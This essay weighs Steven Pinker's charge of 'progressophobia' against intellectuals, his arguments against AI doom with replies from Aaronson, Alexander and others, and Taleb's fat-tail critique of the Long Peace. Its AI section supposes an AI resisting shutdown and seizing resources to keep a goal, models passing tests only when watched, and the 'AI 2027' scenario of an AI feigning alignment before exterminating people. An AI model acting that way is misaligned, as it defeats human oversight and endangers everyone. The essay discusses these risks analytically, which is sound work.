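# Progressophobia: Steven Pinker's charge against pessimistic intellectuals, and its use against AI doom

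## What Pinker means by progressophobia, and how well the charge is supported

Progressophobia is Steven Pinker's word for an aversion to the idea that human life has improved and that knowledge can keep improving it. He finds this aversion mainly among intellectuals. Pinker is a psychology professor at Harvard who has written popular books on language, human nature and the history of violence. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that reason, science and humanism, the ideals he associates with the eighteenth-century Enlightenment, have made people healthier, richer, safer and better educated, and that most people haven't noticed. An early chapter, titled "Progressophobia", begins: "Intellectuals hate progress. Intellectuals who call themselves 'progressive' really hate progress."

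Most of the book is data on trends, shown in seventy-five graphs. In *Enlightenment Wars* (2019), a long reply to his critics, Pinker wrote that a billion people had escaped extreme poverty over 25 years. An index of environmental performance rose in 178 of 180 countries in about a decade, though Pinker grants that many human gains over 250 years have damaged the environment. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books picked out an odder example, that an American's chance of dying by lightning has fallen thirty-seven-fold since the start of the twentieth century because of better medicine, forecasting and safety training and the move into cities. In the book, Pinker also dismisses the fear that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity.

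### What the word covers

Pinker accuses intellectuals of disliking the idea of progress, even though they enjoy its benefits. In *The World Might Not Be As Disastrous As We Think It Is*, his own adaptation of the chapter, he notes that they use computers rather than quills and prefer their surgery with anaesthesia. He says they resent the belief that "by understanding the world we can improve the human condition". That belief combines the claim that life has got better with the claim that knowledge made it better and can improve it further. Much of the dispute over the book comes from people who accept the first claim but question the second.

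Progressophobia is easy to confuse with several other attitudes. Pessimism about the future is a forecast, and someone can accept all of Pinker's graphs and still expect a disaster. Declinism, the belief that society is getting worse, contradicts the record, but a person can hold it out of ignorance, without disliking progress. Nearly everyone has a negativity bias, which gives bad events more weight than good ones of the same size, and Pinker treats it as a cause of the gloom. Fear of technology is about particular inventions, so a doctor who has spent a career vaccinating children may still fear engineered viruses.

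A columnist who denies that extreme poverty has fallen fits the word "progressophobia" well if they reach that conclusion first and look for evidence afterwards, even though the statistics are easy to find. Pinker has a near-example in the anthropologist David Graeber, who in 2017 asked on Twitter for "handy rebuttals" to figures showing steep falls in absolute poverty, illiteracy and child labour. Graeber thought it "highly unlikely these numbers are right", attributed them to right-wing think tanks, and admitted to having found no clear rebuttal. A columnist who had never looked at the figures would also be wrong about poverty, but less at fault.

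The charge is harder to apply to the historian David A. Bell. In *The PowerPoint Philosophe*, a hostile review published in The Nation in March 2018, he accepts that rates of extreme poverty, battle deaths and deaths from infectious disease have fallen worldwide, and writes of the "indisputable improvements" of recent centuries. But while Pinker credits the Enlightenment, Bell credits the movements that fought slavery, organised workers and demanded equal rights, and complains that they are almost absent from the book's 576 pages. He plainly believes that people can improve the human condition, so he is not a progressophobe by Pinker's definition. If the word also covered anyone who doubts how much ideas and expertise contributed, it would apply to an ordinary disagreement among historians about causes.

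Laid out as an argument, the charge has three premises:

1. Human life has improved by measurable standards.
2. Intellectuals deny this or ignore it.
3. They do so because of bias and the pursuit of status, and not because of the evidence.

Pinker needs all three to justify the word "progressophobia." Without the last, he would be describing only a mistake, and a phobia is supposed to be more than that.

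### The causes Pinker names

Pinker's explanation begins with memory. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. The resulting error is called availability bias. For example, three times as many English words have k as their third letter as begin with it, but most people think more begin with k, because people retrieve words by their opening sounds. The same shortcut would explain why people think tornadoes kill more Americans than asthma does. Asthma causes over 4,000 deaths a year in the United States, and tornadoes cause around 50.

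The news supplies the examples, because bad things tend to happen suddenly while improvements are slow. A daily paper will report a massacre but miss a long fall in child deaths. Pinker borrows the peace researcher Johan Galtung's idea that a newspaper published once every fifty years would report the rise in life expectancy and skip the celebrity gossip. He also blames newsroom culture, and in *Correct For the Media's Negativity Bias* he accuses journalists of dismissing good news as fluff, corporate PR or government propaganda.

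He also thinks the press has been getting gloomier for decades. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2018), he cited a study that compared the use of positive words such as "improved" with negative ones such as "catastrophe" and found that the tone had been growing more negative since the 1950s, long before social media. The blog Rise With Drew describes the data scientist Kalev Leetaru's version of this analysis, which covered every article the New York Times published between 1945 and 2005. Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022) later found a shift in the same direction. In *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, they used language models to label 23 million headlines from 47 outlets popular in the United States, and found that headlines grew more negative between 2000 and 2019.

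Readers click more often on negative headlines. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy showed different visitors different headlines for the same story. Across 12,448 randomised trials and about 205 million showings, each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. These are relative changes, so one negative word raises the average click rate from 1.39 per cent to about 1.42 per cent. The effect is small, but editors who test every headline will encounter it thousands of times.

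The best evidence that people can see a decline that isn't there comes from Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*. They collected 177 questions that pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether other people's morals had changed. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said that morals had got worse, and the share saying so did not change over the seventy years. They also examined 107 questions about the present, such as whether the respondent had recently been mugged or let a stranger go ahead in a queue. If morals had declined for decades, these answers should have worsened too. Among some 4.5 million respondents between 1965 and 2020, they barely changed, and the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation on average.

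Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases combine. People hear more bad than good about strangers, so the present looks poor. Bad memories fade or soften faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. If so, people should see no decline across years they cannot remember, and they don't. Participants rated the morality of people in general at 5.05 for forty years before the participant's own birth, 5.14 for twenty years before it, 5.13 for the year of birth, and 4.27 for 2021. Mastroianni and Gilbert claim only that their mechanism is a viable candidate, and they studied everyday decency, not poverty or health. Still, their findings are close to the evidence Pinker needs, because they describe a widespread belief in decline that has a psychological explanation and very little actual decline behind it.

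The remaining part of the charge is that gloom brings prestige. In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile tested whether harsh critics seem cleverer than kind ones. She used excerpts from real book reviews, favourable and unfavourable, along with edited versions that changed the verdict but kept the content. Readers judged the negative reviewers more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges had rated the positive review as better and more forceful. They also liked the negative reviewers less. Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes two earlier experiments by Amabile and Glazebrook, in which people became more critical when they felt insecure about their intellectual standing or expected an audience of higher status.

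### Has life improved, and do intellectuals deny it?

Many reviewers agree with Pinker about the record of progress, including some who disliked the book. The Economist's *A future perfect* (2018) called his broad point "surely right". The reviewer for the New York Review, who was scathing about other parts, thought the data analyses "on balance salutary".

The objections mostly concern what the graphs leave out. Bell points to refugee numbers nearing levels not seen since the Second World War, decades of stagnant real wages in rich countries, and a democracy index that gave Hungary and Poland perfect scores. George Washington University's *Review of Enlightenment Now* criticizes the book for discussing extreme inequality without addressing the arguments of philosophers and economists such as Rawls and Sen. There is also no agreed way to weigh one kind of good news against another kind of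 bad news. The New York Review piece mentions an earlier book of this kind, by the economist Julian Simon and Stephen Moore, with 146 tables of encouraging developments. Simon's widow Rita noted in a dissenting preface that governments had killed at least 170 million of their own people in the same century.

Pinker answered in 2019 that he had chosen measures that are difficult to manipulate ("dead bodies are hard to fudge"), taken them from public datasets, and shown each series whole, including reversals such as AIDS in Africa and the American opioid epidemic. Moving the poverty line will shift a curve up or down, he says, but it will not turn a fall into a rise. This is a good defence of each curve, though not a method for combining the curves. The premise doesn't need one, because it requires only that many of the things people care about most have improved a great deal, and they have.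 Whether a good record offers any protection against rare catastrophes is a separate question, on which Pinker's best-known opponent is the risk theorist Nassim Taleb.

The claim about intellectuals has much less support. Pinker relies on the historian Arthur Herman, whose list of "prophets of doom" runs from Schopenhauer and Nietzsche to Foucault and Cornel West, and on the sociologist Robert Nisbet, who wrote in 1980 that scepticism about Western progress had spread to the large majority of intellectuals. Several people on Herman's list died before the fastest gains on most of Pinker's graphs, so they can hardly have denied those gains. Bell counters with generations of socialists and liberals who made a fetish of progress, writers who were thrilled by Soviet smokestacks, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The New York Review's reviewer objects that Pinker writes "intellectuals" without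 any qualification, and holds him to his own advice to declinists that "an anecdote is not a trend".

A survey that asked intellectuals and everyone else the same questions about progress would settle the matter, but the polls in Pinker's chapter are of the general public. They show that large majorities in 11 developed countries thought in late 2015 that the world was getting worse. They also show that in almost every year from 1992 to 2015, most Americans believed crime was rising, though violent crime fell sharply over that period. Pinker says that ordinary people think this way "when they switch into intellectualizing mode", which makes it less clear how his complaint applies to intellectuals in particular.

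There is some indirect evidence. In 2017 polling firms gave a quiz by the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling to 12,000 people in fourteen countries. It had twelve questions on matters such as poverty and vaccination, each with three possible answers, and the correct answer was always the good news. Random guessing would have scored four, but the average was 2.2, so people's errors leaned towards bad news. An audience of health scientists did worse than laypeople on the vaccination question, but that is one audience and one question. In three of Mastroianni and Gilbert's samples, a respondent's level of education, up to a graduate degree, did not predict how much moral decline they saw. Politics did predict it in several samples. Liberals saw decline, but conservatives saw more of it, which is the opposite of what Pinker's joke about progressives implies. Rozado and colleagues also found that headlines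 in right-leaning outlets were more negative, on average, than those in left-leaning ones throughout the period they studied.

This evidence suggests that gloom about the state of the world is a general human failing, which intellectuals share, though it doesn't measure intellectuals directly. A graduate degree doesn't make someone an intellectual, and people's beliefs about kindness may not predict their beliefs about poverty. Pinker's sharper claim, that intellectuals are especially prone to such gloom, would need separate evidence.

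### Explaining critics by their motives

Even if some intellectuals do deny progress, the psychological studies show only a general temptation to be negative, which doesn't establish any particular writer's reasons. Upworthy's visitors were choosing what to click, and Amabile's readers were judging how clever a book reviewer was. Nobody in either study was forming a view about the history of poverty. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) extends the argument about incentives from newsrooms to academic social psychology, which at least brings it closer to scholars. The status incentive also isn't specific to one political side. If harshness makes a writer look clever, then Pinker's scathing chapter about intellectuals should make him look clever in the same way that scathing reviews help his reviewers.

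Bell's rival explanation is that attending to bad news is part of the job. If one chemical factory dumps waste in the water supply while a hundred others obey the rules, a reporter who gives most of the coverage to the offender is doing what her readers need, not suffering from negativity bias. The alarm may also prompt them to watch the whole industry. This is a good defence of reporting, but a weaker defence of a columnist who concludes that pollution is rising, since a list of offenders can't show a trend. Pinker's complaint is strongest against that inference.

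Because the charge explains disagreement by motive, it is also very hard to refute. Junk, in *The Fake News Campaign against Steven Pinker and Enlightenment Now*, writes that Pinker "has already been proven right" about intellectuals, and offers the acerbic reviews in highbrow magazines as proof. A reader commenting on *Pinker responds to the critics of "Enlightenment Now"* (2019), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True, offered a political motive for the criticism, saying that dead white European males, patriarchy and capitalism ran the modern world, and that those are "exactly what they love to hate". Pinker has also explained criticism by motive. *The World's Most Annoying Man* (2019), Current Affairs' reply to Bartlett's Chronicle of Higher Education profile of him, *Why Do People Love to Hate Steven Pinker* (2019), complains that he takes upset opponents as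 further confirmation and explains bad reviews by the finding that people think harsh reviewers are more intelligent.

Counted this way, a friendly review is evidence that the book is right and a hostile one is evidence that the reviewer is a progressophobe. It would be fairer to judge each review by its argument. A review denying that child mortality had fallen would support the charge, but Bell's doesn't, because Bell accepts the improvements and argues about their causes. Book reviewers are also intellectuals, and by Pinker's own account the book got "several effusive reviews for every grumpy one", so if reviews show whether intellectuals hate progress, most of the reviewers don't.

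In *Enlightenment Wars* Pinker is more careful than his defenders. He reserves "progressophobes" for people who claim that a change of definition could make the rising curves fall. He insists that progress is no miracle, that some things get worse while others improve, and that the future "depends entirely on what we do now". He labels his explanations for the anger at the book speculation, and says he is not the best judge of whether the critics were right. He suggests that some literary intellectuals value great art above prosaic things like reducing child mortality, and that humanities scholars resent scientists on their territory. He also borrows a distinction from the blogger Scott Alexander between people who treat politics as medicine, where everyone is looking for the right diagnosis, and people who treat it as war, to whom talk of shared progress sounds like an excuse for privilege.

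Pinker makes the essay's most important concession almost in passing when he writes, citing Rosling, that "most people deny progress not out of pessimism but out of ignorance". He adds that many people change their minds when they see a graph, and cites a study by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler in which graphs corrected the false beliefs even of political partisans. If that is right, most people who think the world is getting worse have bad information and would change their minds if shown better information. "Progressophobia", which suggests dread, would then fit only those who see the figures and still reject them, and nobody in this dispute has counted how many of those people are intellectuals.

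## Pinker's arguments against AI doom, and the replies

When pessimists have to concede that life has improved, Pinker writes, they reply that humanity is heading for a catastrophe, like the man who falls off a roof and says "so far so good" as he passes each floor. For half a century the feared catastrophes were overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an adaptation of this part of *Enlightenment Now*, adds newer ones, including home-made viruses and an AI that turns people into raw materials. Pinker takes nuclear war and climate change seriously, but not AI doom, the view that advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing or permanently disempowering humanity.

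Pinker does not use the word "progressophobia" for the fear of AI, either in this passage or in a 2015 essay that makes many of the same points. In 2026 he uses "doomer". The older word would fit awkwardly, because he says that romantics and Luddites tended to raise the older alarms, while the people who warn about AI are often scientists and technologists. He does carry over from his chapters on progress the suspicion that pessimists who have lost the argument about the past go looking for a future disaster. That suspicion is not evidence about AI either way, and Pinker rests his case mainly on arguments about what intelligence is and how engineers work.

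### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) complained that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Humans often use their brains to beat rivals and hoard resources because they evolved by natural selection, a competitive process. Engineers don't have to build machines that way. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote, and he found it telling that so few prophets of technology imagine an AI that can solve problems but has no desire to dominate anyone. By 2018 he was using the shmoos from the comic strip *Li'l Abner* to illustrate what a designed mind could be like. Shmoos are blobby creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for human diners. To Pinker, fearing that a clever AI will try to conquer people is like fearing that jet planes will start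 carrying off cattle because they fly better than eagles.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically brings ambition. But AI-safety researchers have mostly worried about instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to share intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. One of Pinker's own examples, an AI whose only goal is to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level, can show how this works. If the operators switch the AI off, the level may drift, so it has a reason to stop them. Extra pumps and electricity would help it hold the level steady, so it has a reason to acquire them. People who want the water for something else are in its way. None of this requires the AI to enjoy power or resent its operators. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and a system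 that is good at this should find that control is useful for almost any goal.

People have put this to Pinker more than once. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recalls a panel in Brussels in October 2017. He had just explained the difference between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. Minutes later, he says, Pinker made the mistake that the explanation should have prevented. Pinker's book with the shmoos came out a few months afterwards. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also raised the point with Pinker in a podcast debate. A commenter on the 2022 blog post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* remembers Russell outlining instrumental convergence and challenging Pinker to publish his reasons for calm in a journal.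 The commenter mainly remembers Pinker complaining that worriers project a "will to power" onto software.

None of this shows that a real AI would behave like the dam controller, an imaginary agent with one goal and no scruples. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the thesis may be too unclear to have predicted anything, and that on its best reading it is a poor model of how AI behaves. Arepo disclaims expertise, but the objection is fair and supports Pinker better than his shmoo example does.

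The people who expect doom also need more than instrumental convergence, which explains only why wrong goals would be so dangerous. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute see it. It argues separately that a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would very likely pursue goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. Pinker's argument about dominance fails as a refutation because the danger doesn't depend on the motive he rules out, but he can still say that engineers will get the goals right.

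### Brilliant designers who forget to test

Pinker says the scenarios in which an AI causes disaster by accident are self-refuting. In these scenarios, an AI floods a town to keep a reservoir at the right level, makes paper clips out of everything including people, or maximises happiness by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker argues that they require humans gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but moronic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The AI would also have to be clever enough to rewire brains but too dim to understand a simple request. He says that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, and that a robot would hear "Kill the light" and reach for a pistol only in a television comedy.

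Pinker was right that AI would understand what people want. Current chatbots correctly infer that the owner of a paper-clip factory would like to stay alive. But understanding what people want doesn't guarantee acting in their interest. A con artist understands exactly what his victim wants, and that makes him better at fraud.

In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* (2018), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson loved most of the book and thought other dangers much more imminent than AI. But he noticed that Pinker's reassurance about paper clips conflicts with his reassurance about conquest. If thinking and wanting are separate, a very intelligent system could want something that looks insane to us, just as humans often use great intelligence for base and bizarre ends, and understanding our wishes wouldn't change what it wanted.

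Pinker could reply that designers can give the AI the goal of doing what people mean, so that its understanding would work in our favour. But developers can't write a goal into a language model as they would write a line of code. They adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its answers score well on training examples, and they accept whatever disposition produces those answers. A model with the goal of helping users would score well, but so would one with the goal of getting high scores, or one that behaves well only when someone seems to be checking. The differences may appear only in situations that training didn't cover.

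Suppose a developer finds that its model sometimes lies on a test, and trains it on similar cases until the lying stops. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to recognize this kind of test, and its score would be the same either way. A sensible developer would then test it on quite different cases. If the model was honest there too, that would be good news and an example of the patient engineering Pinker expects.

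But developers can't test every case, and the most important ones, in which an AI has real power over people, are the hardest to test safely. Developers can therefore test carefully and still misjudge how a model will behave in other situations, so an accident doesn't require the foolish designers in Pinker's argument, who skip testing.

Pinker also quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because they just call it building bridges. The remark describes well what AI engineers should count as success, but it isn't evidence that they know how to achieve it.

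His confidence in testing also depends on a forecast that AI will progress slowly. In 2015 he wrote that the accident scenario assumes AI will arrive faster than people can design precautions, and he dismissed it because progress was "hype-defyingly slow". He expected plenty of time for feedback, with humans in control at every stage. This reassurance would be much weaker if progress turned out to be fast.

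Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof AI is not to build one. Aaronson answers that humans built nuclear weapons, for reasons that seemed impeccable at the time. He adds that AI would be harder to contain, since people can copy its code and one bad copy might be enough. He sees little difference between building a good AI to police the bad ones and what the people worried about AI already want.

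### Whether intelligence can keep growing

Pinker's remaining argument, about superintelligence itself, is that the doom scenarios treat intelligence as a magic potion. Animals have a little, humans have more, and a future AI will have an unlimited supply. In his view a mind is instead a "contraption of gadgets", each with its own knowledge of some part of the world. People have gadgets for finding food and charming mates, while computers have others for simulating the climate or sorting records. So he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a human's, a "barely coherent" idea. *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna, connects Pinker's preference for explaining the mind through mechanisms with his research on regular and irregular verbs.

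He adds that a mind has to learn about the world by forming explanations and testing them against reality, and that faster chips won't let it skip the testing. To show that an AI can't skip manufacturing either, Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that instantly designs a faster processor but then has to manufacture it, which takes a fabrication plant, huge amounts of energy and materials from all over the world.

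Aaronson accepts that the gadgets exist, such as a cat's hunting instincts, but thinks general problem-solving ability exists too. Newton had more of it than a dunce, who has more than a chicken. Aaronson doesn't think it matters that measuring this ability may take several numbers. Newton's brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on the food available to his ancestors, so it was probably nowhere near the limit set by physics. Given what Newton did with that brain, Aaronson can't see removing those constraints as a narrow technical matter, like building a faster calculator.

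Aaronson answers the point about physical obstacles by imagining a mammoth seeing humans for the first time. It might have reasoned that they were clever but small and slow, and that cleverness doesn't turn into spears by magic. For a while it would have been right. The analogy is effective against the idea that physical limits make intelligence harmless in the long run, but it is a weaker reason for alarm now, because Aaronson puts the human takeover at between ten thousand and a million years. If an AI needed a hundredth of the shorter figure, Pinker's engineers would have a century to work with. The doom scenarios require an AI that gets past the obstacles much faster than humans did, and the analogy gives no reason to expect one.

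A milder version of Pinker's view holds that greater intelligence is possible but brings diminishing returns. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, published an email exchange with Pinker that grew out of an article making a similar argument. He wrote that these conversations, together with an interview with the economist Robin Hanson, had shifted his views quite a bit. The milder version is easier to defend than the "barely coherent" charge because it accepts that intelligence can increase. But it makes the dispute one of degree, so the measured abilities of actual systems become relevant.

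In 2022, Aaronson's *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* discussed whether ever larger successors of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, could eventually do all the intellectual work that humans do. In the emails that led to the post, Pinker and the AI critic Gary Marcus were among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

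### The exchange of autumn 2026

Four years later, Pinker and Alexander resumed their argument in a month of alarming headlines. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting an AI to act as its developers intend), then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Franzen (2026) describes these events in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill others. Pinker had written in 2018 that most AI experts weren't seriously worried about a robot takeover. That may still have been true of most in 2025, but Bensinger and colleagues pointed out that year that the three most cited living AI scientists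 had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

On 20 September Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Six days later Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He wrote that formal debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and that if rationalists want to bet, they should bet on predictions that someone can verify. He apologised for any offence, stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, and restated his case, starting with the argument about intelligence. He said that every intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and must learn about the world by observation and experiment, whereas the doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals through dull and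 smart humans to an all-knowing machine.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass humans. He grants that improvement will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect it to do so just below the human level.

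He also disputes Pinker's claim that intelligence is a collection of separate gadgets. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and he cites studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. Across generations of AI, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without training aimed at those skills.

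That pattern doesn't prove that intelligence is one thing. Each generation of models has had more data and computing power than the last, which could improve a hundred separate gadgets at once. But Alexander hardly needs intelligence to be one thing, since a hundred gadgets that all outperform people would be as worrying as a potion. His argument is weaker when it moves from "better than the last model" to "better than humans at whatever a takeover would require". His most impressive example is an internal OpenAI model that recently solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. That was an extraordinary feat of reasoning, but it required no experiments, so it is little evidence of how quickly an AI could learn things that can only be discovered by experiment. Pinker's argument has held up best on that point.

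The forecasts have held up much less well. Alexander traces Pinker's doubts about further improvement to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that the models of the day couldn't infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially," less than four years before the Navier-Stokes result.

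Alexander slightly overstates the charge when he says that Pinker seems to have thought further gains implausible at every stage. In 2018 Pinker wrote that the programs "will surely get better", and someone can doubt exponential growth and still expect growth. But Pinker's essays contain misjudgments that Alexander could have cited. In 2015 he thought there would probably never be enough sustained economic motivation to duplicate or exceed the human mind. In 2018 he knew of no projects to build an AGI, and called each AI system an "idiot savant" that could do little outside its intended task. By 2025, as Bensinger and colleagues note, the leading AI companies were openly trying to build machines that can do anything a human can, and a single model could translate, write verse and forecast elections.

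Of Pinker's arguments, this record most weakens his claim that there is no general intelligence for an AI to have more of. It also weakens his argument about testing, because he expected AI to progress slowly enough for engineers to have time for trial and error. It doesn't affect his argument about dominance, because a model can solve Navier-Stokes without having any reason to take over the world. Pinker could therefore be right about the danger even if he was badly wrong about the speed of AI.

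Pinker followed up on 23 November with a far longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens with the grimmer ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In that ending, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment, gives them cures and wealth, and then exterminates them with biological weapons. Four days later Pinker appeared on a podcast episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). The episode notes include the question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, which he had been answering since at least 2015.

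Robbins (2026), in the comic piece *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, grades both men's work in the novelist's voice and gives Pinker the win by two and a half points to one. Robbins usefully observes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, but disagree about what kind of thing it is. Robbins also reports that Pinker thinks AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity protects against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. Naam makes the same point as Pinker about the chip factory. That reliance would protect people only as long as they controlled the factories, and "AI 2027" already allows for this reliance. The AI in that story attacks only after spending about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels.

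## Whether past progress and past false alarms count against catastrophe

The risk theorist Nassim Taleb began his dispute with Pinker six years before *Enlightenment Now* came out, so it was not about "progressophobia". He was criticizing *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker's earlier book on the decline of violence, and especially its chapter on the "Long Peace", the near-absence of wars between great powers and between developed countries since 1945. This View of Life (2012) reported that Taleb posted a short paper calling the Long Peace a statistical illusion, and that Pinker answered on his own website.

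Taleb can accept that the decades since 1945 have been unusually peaceful, but he objects to inferring from this that the risk of a huge war has fallen. His objection matters for AI because people may treat Pinker's graphs of longer, safer lives as a reason to doubt that a catastrophe is coming.

### Two thousand years of war deaths

The objection depends on fat tails. A quantity has a fat tail when rare, extreme events account for much of the total. Height doesn't have one, so adding the tallest person alive to a group of a thousand barely changes the average. But war deaths have a fat tail, so adding the Second World War to a list of a thousand small wars raises the average death toll enormously. Someone who lives between two wars that large will see a low average and may mistake it for the long-run average.

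In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb give the example of H. T. Buckle. In 1858, after nearly forty years of peace, Buckle wrote that war was plainly in steady decline and wondered how much moral feelings had contributed, but the next hundred years were the most murderous in history.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives the full statistical argument, using 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people, from Boudicca's revolt in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State. The records are poor. Estimates of deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, range from 8 million to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb therefore reran the analysis many times with different death tolls and with some wars left out, and the shape of the tail hardly changed.

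That shape is roughly a power law, in which the chance that a war kills more than *K* people is proportional to *K*^(−α). A smaller exponent α means a fatter tail. Their estimate of α for the unadjusted death tolls is about 0.67, which means that wars ten times as deadly are only about five times as rare. Because death tolls rise faster than wars become rarer, the biggest wars dominate the average, which is mathematically infinite for any α of 1 or less.

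Because a war can't kill more people than are alive, Cirillo and Taleb capped deaths at 7.2 billion, the world population in 2015. They used a logarithmic formula that moved this cap to infinity but barely changed the figures for most recorded wars, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. This gave them what they call the shadow mean, the average that the fitted curve implies once it includes wars too rare to have happened yet. After scaling past death tolls up to today's population, they found that wars with at least 145,000 deaths had a recorded average of 17.7 million deaths and a shadow mean of 36.9 million, about 2.1 times as high. With other cut-offs, the ratio ranged from 1.85 to 2.88.

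I wouldn't rely on the exact multiple. No conflict in the data killed more than 19 per cent of humanity, and part of the multiple comes from assuming that the curve continues for larger wars.

If very large wars arrive at random at a constant average rate, a sixty-year gap between them is unremarkable. Wars that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, with a standard deviation of 114 years. At that rate, a gap of at least sixty years has about a 52 per cent chance. Scaling past death tolls to today's population shortens the average wait to 35 years and lowers the chance to about 18 per cent.

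Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data are "not in favor (nor against)" a real change in the risk of war. That is right, because sixty quiet years are too few to show a fall in the risk or to rule one out. But Cirillo and Taleb don't always keep to this conclusion. They end the same paper by calling humanity "as violent as usual", and in a chapter of Taleb's later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), they assert that the risk "has not been decreasing".

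### Pinker's answer

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker replied that Taleb had attacked a book he hadn't read carefully. He wrote that the Long Peace is "a fact about the past" and that *Better Angels* repeatedly denies that it makes a major war impossible. He also argued that the Long Peace is only one of the declines in the book. Murder, slavery, torture and cruelty to animals are statistically quite different from war, and nobody expects a sudden, massive return of slave auctions. The economist Michael Spagat agrees that much of the book would hold even if its claim about war were wrong.

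Pinker also has evidence besides the length of the gap. Conscription and military spending as a share of GDP had fallen, territorial conquest had nearly vanished, and developed countries no longer seriously discussed fighting one another. This is the right sort of evidence because it concerns the causes of war and can be assessed without waiting three centuries for more data. But it can go out of date, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has weakened the point about conquest.

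Pinker's most useful reply is that wars can become less likely while the worst possible war becomes more destructive, so the question of whether the world is "safer" overall has no clear answer. Cirillo and Taleb call this incoherent, because when a distribution has a fat tail, the extremes determine almost all of the average. But Pinker is talking about how often wars happen, and they are talking about how many deaths to expect. Someone can consistently believe that wars have become less frequent without knowing how many deaths to expect.

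By the time of *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker was himself appealing to fat tails. In an essay adapted from the book, he wrote that the few data points far out along the tail "generally misbehave", making estimation impossible, and that "all we know is that very bad things can happen."

This helps neither side much, but it hurts Pinker's case more than he acknowledges. It is an equally good objection to reading a precise chance of disaster off a curve, including Cirillo and Taleb's doubled average, and to inferring safety from the quiet part of the record. The same essay also groups unknown probabilities with tiny ones when it warns against "exotic scenarios with minuscule or unknown probabilities", but an unknown probability isn't necessarily small.

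### Eighty quiet years

Eighty years without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, the chance of getting through eighty years is 0.99 to the 80th power, or about 0.45. At 0.1 per cent, it is about 0.92. Eighty years of calm are therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, although the two risks differ tenfold.

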